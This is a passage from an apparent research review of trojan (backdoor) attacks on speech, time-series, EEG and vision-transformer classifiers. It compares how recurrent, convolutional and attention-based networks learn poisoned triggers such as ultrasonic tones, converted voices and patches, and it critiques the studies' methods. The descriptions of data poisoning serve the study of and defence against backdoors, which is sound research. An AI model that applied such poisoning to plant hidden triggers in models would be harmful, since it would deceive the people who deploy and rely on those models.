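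The trojans triggered by inserted words probably lasted because those words almost never occur in ordinary reviews, so clean training did little to change the network's response to them. Features of a translator's or chatbot's style do occur in ordinary sentences, which clean training paired with correct labels. The study did not apply the same extra training to its LSTM, so it doesn't show whether a trojan in a recurrent network would last as long.

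## Speech commands: one trigger tested on two convolutional networks and an LSTM

Unlike the text studies, *Can You Hear It?* trained two convolutional networks and an LSTM on the same data with the same trigger. The task was to recognise single spoken words, and the trigger was a tone too high for people to hear. Both convolutional networks learned the trojan more easily than the LSTM. This is the clearest evidence for the view that convolutional networks are easier to trojan. But the three networks also differed in other ways, and the gap nearly vanished in later experiments that used stronger triggers or more poisoned recordings.

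### The tone and the three networks

The recordings came from Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second clips that each contain one word. The researchers used 21,312 clips of ten words in one set of experiments and 58,252 clips of 30 words in another. They added a 21 kHz tone to some training clips and relabeled them "off" in the ten-word version and "on" in the 30-word version.

A digital recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, the number of measurements per second. The original clips had 16,000 measurements per second, so they contained nothing above 8 kHz. The researchers converted them to 44,100 per second so that they could hold the tone. The converted clips had almost no other sound in the tone's frequency range, which probably made the tone easier to learn than it would be among real high-pitched noise.

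Software cut each clip into overlapping 25-millisecond frames, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and summarised the frequencies in each frame as a short list of numbers. The networks received these lists instead of the sound wave. Side by side, the lists form a grid that a convolutional network can treat as an image. Speech and image classifiers often have similar architectures for this reason, and *SPBA* (2025), a study of speech trojans, argues that this similarity makes them equally susceptible to trojans. An LSTM can instead read the lists one after another.

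The table describes the three networks. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the accuracies are for networks without a trojan.

| Network | Weights and biases | Clean accuracy, 10 / 30 words | Average epochs of training, 10 / 30 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 284,778 | 90.1% / 87.6% | 221 / 251 |
| Large convolutional | 5,975,882 | 95.7% / 95.1% | 182 / 103 |
| LSTM with attention | 180,569 | 91.3% / 91.5% | 71 / 83 |

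The large network was the speech network that Liu, Ma and colleagues had trojaned in 2018.

The tone lasted between 20 ms and one second, and the researchers placed it at the beginning, middle or end of the clip. They also tried a scattered version, with the tone split into five equal pieces spread over the clip. In the main tests they poisoned 20 to 80 clips for the convolutional networks and 40 to 160 for the LSTM. Eighty clips made up 0.59% of the ten-word training data and 0.21% of the 30-word data. The researchers ran every experiment 15 times.

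They measured the attack success rate on the whole test set, apparently including clips of the target word. If so, a network with no trojan would have scored roughly 10% with ten words and 3% with 30.

### Where the tone worked and where it did not

With a 20 ms tone in the middle of the clip, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on both convolutional networks once the researchers had poisoned 200 clips. It succeeded less often on the LSTM. Success rates on the LSTM were also lower in the main tests, although the researchers had poisoned twice as many clips.

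The LSTM had higher clean accuracy than the small convolutional network on both sets of words, so it was not simply a worse classifier. Poisoning lowered this accuracy by at most about half a percentage point with ten words and raised it slightly with 30.

Longer tones worked better on all three networks. On the convolutional networks, a tone of 250 ms or more gave a high success rate with only 20 poisoned clips, and its position hardly mattered. Short tones worked better on the large convolutional network than on the small one. The researchers thought the deeper network was better at learning features from a few examples.

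Each network had a different best position for a short tone. On the small convolutional network, the middle was the worst position, probably because the tone overlapped with the spoken word. On the large convolutional network, the beginning was slightly better than the other positions. On the LSTM, the end was best.

The scattered tone clearly beat the continuous one on the LSTM and on the small convolutional network. On the large network it was better only when the tone lasted 20 ms in total. The researchers' explanation was that a trigger works better when it affects more frames. The arithmetic supports this. A tone of length L ms overlaps with about

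(L + 25) / 10

frames, because each frame is 25 ms long and a new one starts every 10 ms. A continuous 20 ms tone therefore affects four or five of the roughly 98 frames in a clip. Each 4 ms piece of the scattered version affects about three, so the five pieces affect about 15. At 80 ms the advantage is smaller, about 20 frames against ten.

The researchers also played the tone to a phone running the small convolutional network. In silence, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time from home cinema speakers up to a metre away, but ordinary speech usually drowned out the tone. They didn't run this test on the LSTM, partly because the attack had worked less well on it.

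### Whether attention protected the LSTM

The researchers attributed the LSTM's resistance to its attention layer. *A neural attention model for speech command recognition* (de Andrade, Leo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the network's design, which combines recurrence with convolution and attention. The network first applies convolutional filters along the clip. Two bidirectional LSTM layers then produce an output for each moment. An attention layer uses the output from the middle of the clip to weight the outputs, and passes their weighted average to three ordinary layers that identify the word.

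The network called an LSTM combines recurrence with convolutional layers and attention. Comparing it with two convolutional networks is therefore a poor test of convolution against recurrence.

As evidence for their explanation, the researchers plotted the attention weights of an LSTM trained on 200 poisoned clips, each with a 20 ms tone in the middle. The weights did not highlight the tone. The researchers concluded that the attention layer was more robust to the attack, and that trojaning the LSTM could be difficult unless the trigger's position, length or type was well chosen. Their explanation is based on attention and does not involve recurrence.

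Attention could have this effect. Suppose a clip has 98 frames, and the 20 that contain the informative part of the word each have an attention score of 3, while the other 78 have a score of 0. Since e^3 is about 20, the 20 informative frames together get 84% of the weight. If the tone affects five of the other frames, they get only about 1% in total, and the tone would have to change their contents enormously to change the answer.

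But if training raises the scores of those five frames to 6, their share rises to 81%. Attention can therefore weaken or amplify a trigger's effect, depending on whether the network has learned to attend to it. In the trojaned transformers that Lyu examined, some attention heads did shift to the trigger. BERT, which also relies heavily on attention, was about as easy to trojan as an LSTM, or easier, in most of the text experiments.

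The plotted weights are also weaker evidence than they seem. Because the LSTM layers are bidirectional, their output at each frame depends on the whole clip. The network could detect the tone in one frame, carry that information to the middle of a vowel, and use it there while giving the tone's own frame almost no weight. Even if the tone had no effect on the network, the plot wouldn't show why. A network that had failed to learn the trojan for another reason, such as too little training, would also not respond to the tone.

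The LSTM's best trigger position, the end of the clip, is also hard to explain. In *BadNL*, a one-character trigger also worked best at the end of a review, which is consistent with a network retaining recent input better than earlier input. But this speech network processes the clip in both directions and bases its attention on the middle, so the beginning and the end should work about equally well. The end of a clip may contain less speech on average, but the researchers did not test this.

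### Size, training time and early stopping

The LSTM had 37% fewer weights and biases than the small convolutional network and 97% fewer than the large one, so if a trojan needs spare capacity, the LSTM had the least room for one.

It also trained for less time. The researchers stopped training once the loss on a held-out validation set had not improved for 20 epochs, then restored the best weights up to that point. This rule tracks the network's progress on the data as a whole, and poisoned clips are a tiny part of that data. A network that learns the words quickly may therefore stop training before it has learned the trojan.

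On 30 words, the small convolutional network trained for 251 epochs on average, so with 80 poisoned clips it encountered a poisoned example about 20,000 times. The LSTM trained for 83 epochs, so with 160 poisoned clips it had only about 13,300 such encounters. That is a third fewer, even though doubling the number of poisoned clips seems to favour the attacker.

Training time can't be the whole explanation. The large convolutional network, trained on 30 words, was the easiest to trojan even though it processed poisoned clips fewer times than the LSTM did, about 8,200 times (80 clips over 103 epochs). But it was also 33 times the LSTM's size. The small convolutional network was closer to the LSTM in size but trained three times as long, so neither comparison isolates the effect of architecture.

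The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, may also have mattered. All three networks used 0.0001, whereas de Andrade and colleagues started theirs at 0.001. They reported 94.3% accuracy on all the words in the first version of the collection, almost three percentage points more than the LSTM reached here on 30 words. The two studies prepared the sound differently, but the gap hints that this LSTM had not finished learning.

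*Can You Hear It?* did not include an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, to test whether attention was responsible. Four networks would be enough: one with both recurrence and attention, one with only recurrence, one with only attention, and one with neither. All four would need the same early convolutional layers, about the same number of weights, and the same number of exposures to poisoned clips during training. If attention protects a network, the two networks that have it should resist a short tone, whether or not they are recurrent. If recurrence does, the LSTM should still resist the tone without its attention layer.

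### Replacing ordinary layers with an LSTM

One comparison in *PBSM*, by Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), is close to half of this ablation. They built a network with six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, then made a second version by replacing the fully connected layers with an LSTM layer. They described no attention layer in either. The two versions recognised ten words almost equally well, with clean accuracies of 95.3% and 95.6%.

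The researchers attacked both versions, using a 100 ms ultrasonic tone and a short, loud signal as triggers. Both triggers worked well on the purely convolutional version, but at poisoning rates below 1% they were almost ineffective on the version with the LSTM layer. Because the two networks had the same convolutional layers, this is better evidence than *Can You Hear It?* that recurrence can make a trojan harder to learn. It is also evidence that attention isn't the only explanation. However, the two versions probably also differed in their number of weights, and the paper doesn't report whether they trained for equally long.

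Cai and colleagues concluded that recurrent layers make speech classifiers more resistant to trojans. They reasoned that convolutional networks are better at finding local patterns and LSTMs at following sequences, so a trigger for a network with an LSTM should change the whole recording. A trigger that raised the pitch of the entire clip did work better than the short ones on the LSTM version at low poisoning rates, but it worked worse than them on the purely convolutional version.

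But the researchers also tested ResNet18, a convolutional network with no recurrent layer, and the short triggers failed on it too until the poisoning rate was high enough. Resistance to a short tone is therefore not unique to recurrent networks. When the researchers combined the higher pitch with a short loud signal, the success rate rose above 90% on all three networks as they poisoned more clips.

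### Changing the whole voice

In *VSVC* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the same group then tried a new trigger, using software to make each poisoned clip sound as if a different person were speaking. They attacked an LSTM and three convolutional networks (VGG16, ResNet18 and WideResNet). They repeated each experiment five times and compared the voice trigger with a 100 ms ultrasonic tone.

With 50 poisoned clips, the converted voice succeeded 92% of the time on the LSTM, which the paper reports as 72% higher than the tone. If that means percentage points, the tone succeeded about 20% of the time. With 150 poisoned clips, or 0.63% of the data, the voice succeeded about 100% of the time and the tone about 42%.

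The networks' ranking by vulnerability also changed with the trigger. The converted voice worked slightly better on the LSTM than on VGG16. On VGG16 and WideResNet, the tone was more effective than the voice at low poisoning rates, while on ResNet18 the voice was more effective by up to 38.8%. The researchers suggested that ResNet18 loses local details through its shortcut connections and global average pooling, which would dilute a short tone. If they are right, a convolutional network's vulnerability to a short trigger depends on how it processes the output of its filters, as in the image experiments.

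### Six triggers at a poisoning rate of 1%

*Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes a larger comparison. Stefanos Koffas, the first author of *Can You Hear It?*, is one of the co-authors. The team attacked an LSTM, ResNet-18, a transformer called KWT, and EAT, which combines convolutional and transformer layers. They poisoned 1% of the training data, trained every network for 100 epochs, and averaged three runs. Each cell gives the attack success rate with ten words, then with 30.

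| Trigger | LSTM | ResNet-18 | KWT | EAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short burst of noise | 95.2% / 95.0% | 96.4% / 98.3% | 96.2% / 94.2% | 97.3% / 92.1% |
| Music or everyday sounds | 99.8% / 99.2% | 99.9% / 100% | 99.5% / 99.5% | 99.2% / 99.4% |
| 100 ms ultrasonic tone | 98.6% / 98.1% | 99.3% / 97.5% | 97.1% / 97.1% | 99.1% / 95.3% |
| Audio effects | 91.3% / 98.5% | 95.5% / 93.4% | 91.5% / 93.5% | 87.4% / 81.1% |
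| Higher pitch and short signal | 92.1% / 96.2% | 95.8% / 96.6% | 94.4% / 94.0% | 90.1% / 92.5% |
| Converted voice | 99.6% / 98.0% | 97.6% / 93.0% | 99.2% / 97.0% | 92.3% / 93.1% |

The ultrasonic tone now worked almost equally well on the LSTM and ResNet-18. ResNet-18 was 0.7 points more vulnerable with ten words, and the LSTM was 0.6 points more vulnerable with 30. Across the six triggers, the average success rate was about one point higher on ResNet-18 with ten words and on the LSTM with 30. Differences this small could easily come from chance or from training settings.

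This tone lasted 100 ms, five times as long as the 20 ms tone that the LSTM had difficulty learning. But *VSVC* also used a 100 ms tone, and the LSTM resisted it at 0.63% poisoning. The higher poisoning rate here therefore probably mattered, though the amount of training may also have differed.

Cai and colleagues also varied a trigger's strength while keeping the poisoning rate the same. They raised the pitch of the whole clip by one to seven semitones (a semitone is the distance between neighbouring piano keys).

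| Rise in pitch | LSTM | ResNet-18 | KWT | EAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 semitone | 5.1% | 33.6% | 38.2% | 37.9% |
| 3 semitones | 70.6% | 69.7% | 79.1% | 46.2% |
| 5 semitones | 80.7% | 85.7% | 82.1% | 73.1% |
| 7 semitones | 86.1% | 89.4% | 83.2% | 81.6% |

The LSTM was far more resistant than the other two networks to the weakest trigger, a pitch change of one semitone. At three semitones it was slightly more vulnerable than ResNet-18 and far more vulnerable than EAT. A change of pitch affects every frame, so the LSTM's resistance at one semitone can't be explained by the trigger being short. It seems to have been more resistant to weak triggers in general.

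Adding a short, high-pitched signal to a five-semitone rise increased the success rate by 11.4 points on the LSTM and 10.1 points on ResNet-18. At this poisoning rate, the LSTM learned to use the short signal as well as the convolutional network did, which weakens the idea that LSTMs overlook short signals.

### An LSTM with attention, trained as long as the others

*EmoAttack* (Yao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) offers another check on the attention explanation, because its LSTM also had an attention mechanism, though of a different design. Yao, Xing and colleagues trained both this LSTM and ResNet18 for 60 epochs, avoiding the difference in training time that complicates *Can You Hear It?*. The table gives the success rate and the corresponding number of poisoned clips.

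| Trigger | ResNet18 | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|
| Patch on the spectrogram | 99.97%, 550 clips | 99.98%, 550 clips |
| Ultrasonic tone | 97.8%, 350 clips | 97.7%, 400 clips |
| Short burst of noise | 94.2%, 300 clips | 93.6%, 350 clips |
| Music or everyday sounds | 93.3%, 450 clips | 92.5%, 400 clips |
| Higher pitch and short signal | 99.98%, 300 clips | 99.9%, 300 clips |
| Converted voice | 99.98%, 250 clips | 99.8%, 250 clips |
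| Emotional speech | 99.99%, 50 clips | 99.96%, 50 clips |

For the last trigger, software changed the emotion in the speaker's voice, usually from neutral. Fifty poisoned clips were enough for both networks, so this LSTM did not need more examples when the trigger was strong. With the tone, it needed 50 more clips than ResNet18, which may reflect a small remaining advantage for the convolutional network. However, the counts mostly change in steps of 50, and with everyday sounds the LSTM needed 50 fewer clips than ResNet18.

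These figures describe attacks that had already reached high success rates, so they can't show how the networks differed at 20 or 40 poisoned clips, the numbers *Can You Hear It?* used in many of its tests. Together with the 2023 results, they suggest that convolutional networks help the attacker mainly by learning a weak or short trigger from fewer poisoned examples. When the trigger is strong or there are many poisoned examples, both types of network learn the trojan almost perfectly.

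### Speech trojans in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have mostly stopped testing recurrent networks. In *Pmeta-TLA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) attacked four speech classifiers, none of them recurrent. The ultrasonic tone still worked, with success rates from 93.5% to 95.4% using 400 to 500 poisoned clips. The converted voice, the most effective of the older triggers, needed 300 to 400 clips.

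Their own trigger converts the voice in only part of a clip. They placed the converted part at the beginning, middle or end and found no significant difference in attack success (p = 0.98, where values below 0.05 usually count as significant). Position did matter for the LSTM in *Can You Hear It?*, but a converted voice is a richer trigger than the 20 ms tone used there, so the difference may not be due to architecture.

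The task can also make a trigger's position matter. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) trojaned speech language models, in which an encoder converts sound into a form that a language model can process. The attack worked with every encoder tested, though least well with wav2vec. A single trigger was enough to change the model's answer about a speaker's gender, age or emotion. To corrupt a transcript, the attackers had to repeat the trigger throughout the recording, because a single trigger did not affect words far from it.

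## Time series: one attack tested on convolutional and recurrent classifiers

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the voltage of a heartbeat, the electricity used by a household appliance or the movements of a smartwatch. Researchers classify time series with both convolutional and recurrent networks, so they can train both kinds on the same poisoned data. In the speech experiments, convolutional networks needed fewer poisoned examples than LSTMs to learn a weak or short trigger. Experiments on time series can test whether this holds for other signals.

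### Several triggers on three networks

In *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022) attacked an LSTM and two convolutional networks: TCN, which was designed for sequences, and a ResNet with filters that slide along time. They used a poisoning rate of 10% on 13 public datasets, including heartbeats, spoken digits, hand gestures and network traffic. Without poisoning, average accuracy was 79% for TCN and ResNet and 78% for the LSTM.

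The simplest trigger was a fixed pattern, the nearest equivalent of a patch on an image. It replaced the first 5% of the measurements with alternating maximum and minimum values. Another trigger, static noise, imitated the hum that mains electricity leaves in heartbeat recordings. It ran through the whole series at 10% of the signal's range.

For the third trigger, a small network called a generator made a different faint pattern for each series. The attackers alternated between training the generator and training a classifier. The generator learned which changes pushed the classifier towards the target class, and the classifier learned to respond to those changes. In one version, the attackers gave this classifier to the victim. In another, they used the generator only to poison the data, and the victim trained a new classifier. They also trained one generator on ten datasets and used it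 to poison all 13.

The paper gives a separate success rate for each dataset. The table averages them, counting every dataset equally.

| Trigger | TCN | ResNet | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 52% | 53% | 52% |
| Static noise | 75% | 75% | 72% |
| Generated pattern, data poisoning only | 82% | 82% | 81% |
| Pattern from the shared generator, data poisoning only | 81% | 81% | 78% |
| Generated pattern, attacker trains the classifier | 99% | 99% | 99% |

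Whether the network was convolutional or recurrent made little difference. The LSTM seems to have been slightly harder to trojan, since the attack with static noise had its lowest success rate on the LSTM in 11 of the 13 datasets. But the average gap was never more than about three percentage points, while replacing that fixed pattern with a generated one added about 30 points on every network.

Results from the generated patterns may understate the differences between architectures. Jiang and colleagues let the attacker know which architecture the victim used, and a generator trained against an LSTM can find patterns that suit it. However, static noise and the fixed pattern, which did not adapt to the architecture, also produced similar results on all three networks.

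Attack success can differ far more between two networks of the same type than it did between these families. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the generated trigger succeeded on a ResNet-34 97.7% of the time with spoken digits, 98.7% with heartbeats and 94.1% with gestures. On the ResNet in the 2022 study, the rates were 78.9%, 86.2% and 76.7% for datasets with the same names, also at a poisoning rate of 10%. The clean accuracies differed as well, so the data preparation or training probably differed between the two studies.

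### What a success rate of 50% means

On some of these datasets, a success rate near 50% may mean that there was no trojan, rather than one that worked half the time. Eight of the 13 datasets have only two classes, and Jiang and colleagues did not mention leaving out triggered series that already belonged to the target class. If they included those series, a clean network that ignored the trigger would score about 50% whenever the two classes were equally common. The fixed pattern's scores of 48% to 52% on BirdChicken, a two-class dataset of 40 series, would then amount to no effect.

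Ordinary classification errors also raise the success rate that would be measured without a trojan. On KickvsPunch, which has 26 recordings of people moving, the clean networks were right only 51% to 54% of the time, so the fixed pattern's success rate of 53% to 55% on that dataset is no evidence of a trojan.

The trigger clearly had an effect on the spoken digits. With the fixed pattern, the trojaned networks put 52% to 57% of triggered series in the target class. A network without a trojan should have put roughly 10% there at most, since the dataset has ten classes and the clean networks were right at least 94% of the time.

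Testing the trigger on a clean network would settle such doubts. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), a study of networks that classify brain signals, did this and found very low success rates on clean networks, so the much higher rates on its poisoned networks were due to the poisoning. Jiang and colleagues reported no such baseline. If a clean network's success rate on a two-class dataset was 50%, a rate of 75% on the poisoned network means that the trigger changed the answer for only half of the series it could have affected. Correcting for this baseline would also double the gaps between architectures, though a two-point gap would still become only four points.

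### Whether short inputs make a patch ineffective

Jiang and colleagues attributed the fixed pattern's poor results to the low dimension of time series. A series usually has fewer values than an image, and those values depend on one another, so the team argued that a small fixed pattern stands out less. They also thought the signal's natural peaks and troughs could mask the pattern's sudden jumps.

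Their own datasets give little support to the part about dimension. A gesture recording has 315 steps with three measurements each, or 945 numbers, which is more than the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit in *BadNets*. Yet the fixed pattern worked on 43% to 46% of gestures, while a single bright pixel worked on more than 99% of digits. A KickvsPunch recording has at least 16,988 numbers, over five times as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the pattern did no better there. The gesture dataset also has eight classes, so the two-class problem doesn't explain its low rate.

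The argument about peaks and troughs is more plausible. The bright pixel lay in a corner that was dark in every clean image, but every clean series has a maximum and a minimum. A network therefore can't recognise the trigger from extreme values alone and has to learn that they alternate at the start of the series.

Patches can work well on time series. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced 15 steps of each poisoned series with random noise. On ElectricDevices, a dataset of household power use with only 96 steps per series, this succeeded at least 97.8% of the time on two recurrent and two convolutional networks. Jiang and colleagues had reached 46.5% to 47.8% on the same dataset with the fixed pattern. Huang and colleagues used a far higher poisoning rate, 50%, which may explain much of the difference.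 But if low dimension prevented a network from learning a patch, more poisoned data would not have helped this much.

### Adding a trojan to a finished network

*TrojanTime* studied an attacker who has a trained network but none of its training data. The attacker makes substitute data, as Liu, Ma and colleagues had done when they faced the same problem with image networks. The attacker takes an unrelated dataset, resizes its series to fit the network, and alters each one until the network assigns it to a chosen class. Repeating this for every class produces substitute data that covers all the classes the network can predict.

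The attackers then added the trigger to copies of these examples and trained the network further, so that it would output the target class for triggered series and its original output for the others. They also froze the batch normalization layers, which rescale values inside the network using statistics from the original training data.

The experiments tested four architectures on eight datasets. InceptionTime and TCN are convolutional, and MACNN combines convolution with attention. LSTM-FCN is a hybrid that runs an LSTM beside a stack of convolutional layers and merges their outputs. Two of the five triggers were patches that replaced part of the series, and three were sine waves of different frequencies added to the whole series. The table gives averages over the published results.

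| Network | Success, all triggers | Success, patches | Success, sine waves | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACNN | 85% | 89% | 82% | 84% | 59% |
| InceptionTime | 81% | 94% | 73% | 82% | 68% |
| TCN | 70% | 81% | 63% | 80% | 69% |
| LSTM-FCN | 65% | 89% | 48% | 81% | 72% |

The attack's average success rate was lowest on the LSTM hybrid, but it varied by 15 points among the other three models and was only five points higher on TCN than on the hybrid. The hybrid's low average comes entirely from the sine waves. With patches, it was as vulnerable as MACNN and more vulnerable than TCN.

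MACNN's high success rate is misleading because the attack often ruined the network's accuracy on clean data. On Haptics, a five-class dataset of hand movements, all five triggers worked 100% of the time, but clean accuracy fell from 50% to 19.5%. The network was probably assigning nearly every series to the target class, with or without the trigger. The victim would notice this at once, so it hardly counts as a trojan. The hybrid lost the least clean accuracy, nine points on average compared with 25 for MACNN. It may therefore seem more resistant partly because the same training procedure changed it less.

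The results also seem to vary a lot between runs. On ECG5000, a heartbeat dataset, the fixed patch has a success rate of 72.1% against LSTM-FCN in the main results, but 99.9% in a later test in the same paper, apparently with the same settings. That difference is larger than the gap between LSTM-FCN and any other network in the overall averages.

Freezing batch normalization during training had an even bigger effect. Without it, the success rate on the heartbeat data fell from 99.9% to 7.0% for LSTM-FCN and from 100% to 19.6% for InceptionTime. An attacker who skipped this step might have concluded that both architectures resisted trojans.

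### Unlearning the trojan

*TrojanTime* also proposed a defence, based on the observation that the later layers of a trojaned network respond unusually strongly to triggered series. The defender runs a partly poisoned dataset through the network, ranks the series by the strength of this response, and treats the top 5% as suspect. The defender then trains the network further, rewarding correct answers on the remaining series and penalising it for giving the poisoned labels to the suspect ones. The penalty starts at ten times the weight of the ordinary training and gradually falls to match it.

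The claim that this defence works better on LSTMs is based on a comparison of LSTM-FCN with just one convolutional network, InceptionTime, on four datasets. Across the two patch triggers, the attack's average success rate fell from 83% to 10% on LSTM-FCN and from 94% to 36% on InceptionTime.

One small dataset, Coffee, accounts for most of that difference. On LSTM-FCN, the defence reduced the attack's success rate on Coffee to 0%, but clean accuracy also fell from 100% to 46.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Because the network no longer worked, the 0% success rate is not evidence that the defence repaired it. On InceptionTime, the trojan remained largely intact on Coffee. Without this dataset, the success rates after the defence were 13% on LSTM-FCN and 18% on InceptionTime, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

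The researchers credited the LSTM's ability to identify patterns over time. But a trigger in a time series is itself such a pattern, so this ability should also help a network learn the trojan. They also did not test LSTM-FCN without its LSTM, so they could not attribute even a clear advantage to recurrence. Perhaps triggered series stood out more in this network's later layers, which would make the suspect series easier to find. Counting how many of the suspect series contained the trigger would test this.

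### Matching the trigger to the network

The LSTM hybrid's weakness to patches but not to sine waves suggests that architectures differ in which triggers they learn easily. Huang and colleagues looked for such differences in how networks respond to frequency. They added a faint wave of a single frequency to every series in a dataset and measured how much it increased a trained network's loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. They repeated this for every frequency to profile the network's sensitivity.

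The comparison covered five classifiers: an LSTM, a bidirectional recurrent network (BiRNN), a simple convolutional network, TCN, and DynamicConv, which combines convolution with self-attention. The recurrent networks were more sensitive to low frequencies, meaning slow changes, and the others to middle and high frequencies. This fits how the networks work, since a short filter responds directly to abrupt local changes, while a recurrent state accumulates evidence over many steps.

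The researchers then attacked the five networks on eight datasets with several triggers. Each triggered series had its own randomly chosen target class, which makes the task harder than always producing the same class. The noise patch was the same for every series with a given target. Another trigger, PGD, used the network's weights to calculate small changes to each series that pushed it towards the target. The researchers' own method, FreqBack, also fitted a pattern to each series but favoured the frequencies the network was sensitive to. The table gives the published success rates, averaged over the eight datasets.

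| Network | Noise patch | PGD | FreqBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | 93% | 93% | 97% |
| Simple convolutional | 76% | 74% | 89% |
| BiRNN | 75% | 87% | 99% |
| LSTM | 58% | 64% | 95% |
| DynamicConv | 50% | 91% | 99% |

The noise patch results give some support to the claim about convolutional networks. The patch worked better on both purely convolutional networks than on the LSTM, though it worked about as well on BiRNN as on the simpler convolutional network. It also became less effective on recurrent networks as the series got longer. On the 96-step power data, it worked about 98% of the time on both the LSTM and BiRNN. On the 315-step gesture data, it worked 28.4% of the time on BiRNN and 15.9% on the LSTM, which is close to random guessing among eight classes. On the same gesture data, it still worked 98.9% of the time on the simple convolutional network and 56.8% on TCN.

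A fading memory would explain this pattern and would fit BiRNN's higher score, since BiRNN reads in both directions. But the power dataset also had 8,926 training series and the gesture dataset only 352, so the recurrent networks may have had too little data. The ranking also differed on the shortest series, 30 steps from a smartwatch, where the patch worked about 84% of the time on the LSTM, 85% on BiRNN and only 33% on the simple convolutional network.

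FreqBack had the most difficulty with the simple convolutional network, while its success rate on the recurrent networks was close to 100%. Huang and colleagues concluded that earlier triggers had failed because they disturbed the wrong frequencies, but their own ablation makes this doubtful. When they stopped matching the trigger to the sensitivity profile, the average success rate fell by at most 2.9 points on any of seven datasets and rose slightly on three. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, probably fitting the trigger to each series and repeatedly retraining the network on the result. They also tried restricting the trigger to low or high frequencies, but they published only averages over all five networks, so we can't tell whether low frequencies work better on recurrent ones.

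The sine waves in *TrojanTime* offer a rough check on Huang and colleagues' profiles. As the wave slowed, its success rate on LSTM-FCN rose from 40% to 49% and then 56%, while on MACNN it fell from 87% to 84% and then 75%. We would expect both changes from those profiles. However, much of the rise on LSTM-FCN again comes from the Coffee dataset. Without it, the rates are 45%, 52% and 50%.

Huang and colleagues also repeated two older attacks. The generated trigger of Jiang and colleagues, with a single target class, had average success rates of 95% to 98% on all five networks. This agrees with the original finding that the architecture hardly matters for this trigger, though the attackers poisoned half of the data and controlled the training. The other attack was TimeTrojan, from *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification* (2022), which reported 100% success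 in most of its tests on six classifiers. In the repeat, on three datasets, it succeeded at least 93% of the time on both recurrent networks. Its only poor result was 56.4%, on the simple convolutional network.

### Brain signals and forecasts

Attacks on medical signals are a practical concern, but few comparisons include a recurrent network. In one of Huang and colleagues' datasets, the task was to tell from EEG recordings of electrical brain activity whether a person's eyes were open or closed. FreqBack succeeded at least 96% of the time on each of the five networks. The noise patch succeeded 97.5% of the time on BiRNN and 100% on both purely convolutional networks, but only 50% on the LSTM. The poisoning had also ruined that LSTM as a classifier, cutting its clean accuracy from 97.5% to 50%, so the attack's low success rate is not evidence that the LSTM resisted the trojan. With 80 test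 recordings, differences of a few percentage points between the other networks mean little.

Within the convolutional family, EEG results vary about as much as they did in *TrojanTime*. *Active Poisoning* (2024) tested three convolutional networks with a sine-wave trigger and a 5% poisoning rate. When the attackers chose which recordings to poison at random, the success rate was 92.3% on EEGNet, 79.5% on ShallowCNN and 77.1% on DeepCNN. When they chose recordings by various measures of usefulness, the average success rates rose to 97.1%, 97.3% and 91.4%. The gap between the most and least vulnerable networks shrank from 15 percentage points to six, so a better attack reduced the effect of architecture here too.

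Forecasting, where a network predicts future values, is a newer target. *BadTime* (2025) lists seven earlier trojan attacks on time series classifiers but only one on forecasting, which could alter predictions up to 12 steps ahead. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) names transformers and diffusion models as the leading forecasters. Diffusion models produce a forecast by gradually removing noise. Researchers who attack these models therefore have little reason to include an LSTM, and a comparison of convolutional and recurrent forecasters under the same trojan is hard to find.

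## Vision transformers and state-space models: trojans in newer image networks

Image classifiers no longer have to be convolutional. Vision transformers use attention to relate the parts of an image, and visual state-space models read the parts one after another while carrying a state forward, as an LSTM does. Researchers can train convolutional networks and both newer types on the same photographs and attack them with the same triggers. If convolution is what makes image classifiers easy to trojan, the newer networks should be harder to attack.

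### How a vision transformer reads an image

A vision transformer, or ViT, first cuts the image into square patches. If each patch is 16 pixels wide, a 224×224-pixel image gives 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. The network multiplies every patch by the same grid of weights to turn it into a list of numbers, then adds numbers that mark the patch's position.

Attention layers then let each patch draw on all the others. For every patch the network computes a query and a key, which are lists of d numbers. The score that patch i gives to patch j is

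s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

where the dot means multiplying the query and the key entry by entry and adding up the products. The network then weights and combines the patches by these scores, as a text transformer does with words. A patch in one corner can therefore affect the opposite corner in a single layer, whereas a convolutional network needs many layers to connect them.

A vision transformer still uses a form of convolution, because applying the same weights to every patch amounts to sliding a large filter across the image 16 pixels at a time. That filter could include the checkerboard detector built by hand earlier, which would respond to the trigger in any patch as long as the trigger sat at the same position within the patch. So shared filters give an attacker some of the same advantage in transformers.

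### Whether wide attention hides a small trigger

He, Chen and colleagues (2022) argued in *BadRes* that the rest of an image easily masks a small local trigger because a transformer's attention covers the whole image. This was an early reason to expect some resistance to trojans. If every patch had the same attention score, a trigger filling one of the 196 patches would receive only 0.5% of the weight. But training can raise the trigger's score until it dominates, as it can with text and speech.

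He et al. attacked only transformers, so they had no convolutional network for comparison. They pasted a 16×16 sticker into the bottom-right corner of 10% of the training images. The trojan worked on ViT 99.7% of the time with handwritten digits and 95.6% with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It worked less often with larger photographs: 86.8% of the time on pictures of food and 84.3% on a sample of ImageNet, a large public image collection.

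They resized every image to 224×224, so the sticker filled exactly one patch in all four datasets. The lower rates therefore can't be due to the sticker taking up a smaller share of a high-resolution image, which was their explanation. A more likely reason is that a small picture becomes blurry when enlarged sevenfold, so a sharp sticker stands out more against it than against a detailed photograph. This contrast would also help an attacker on a convolutional network.

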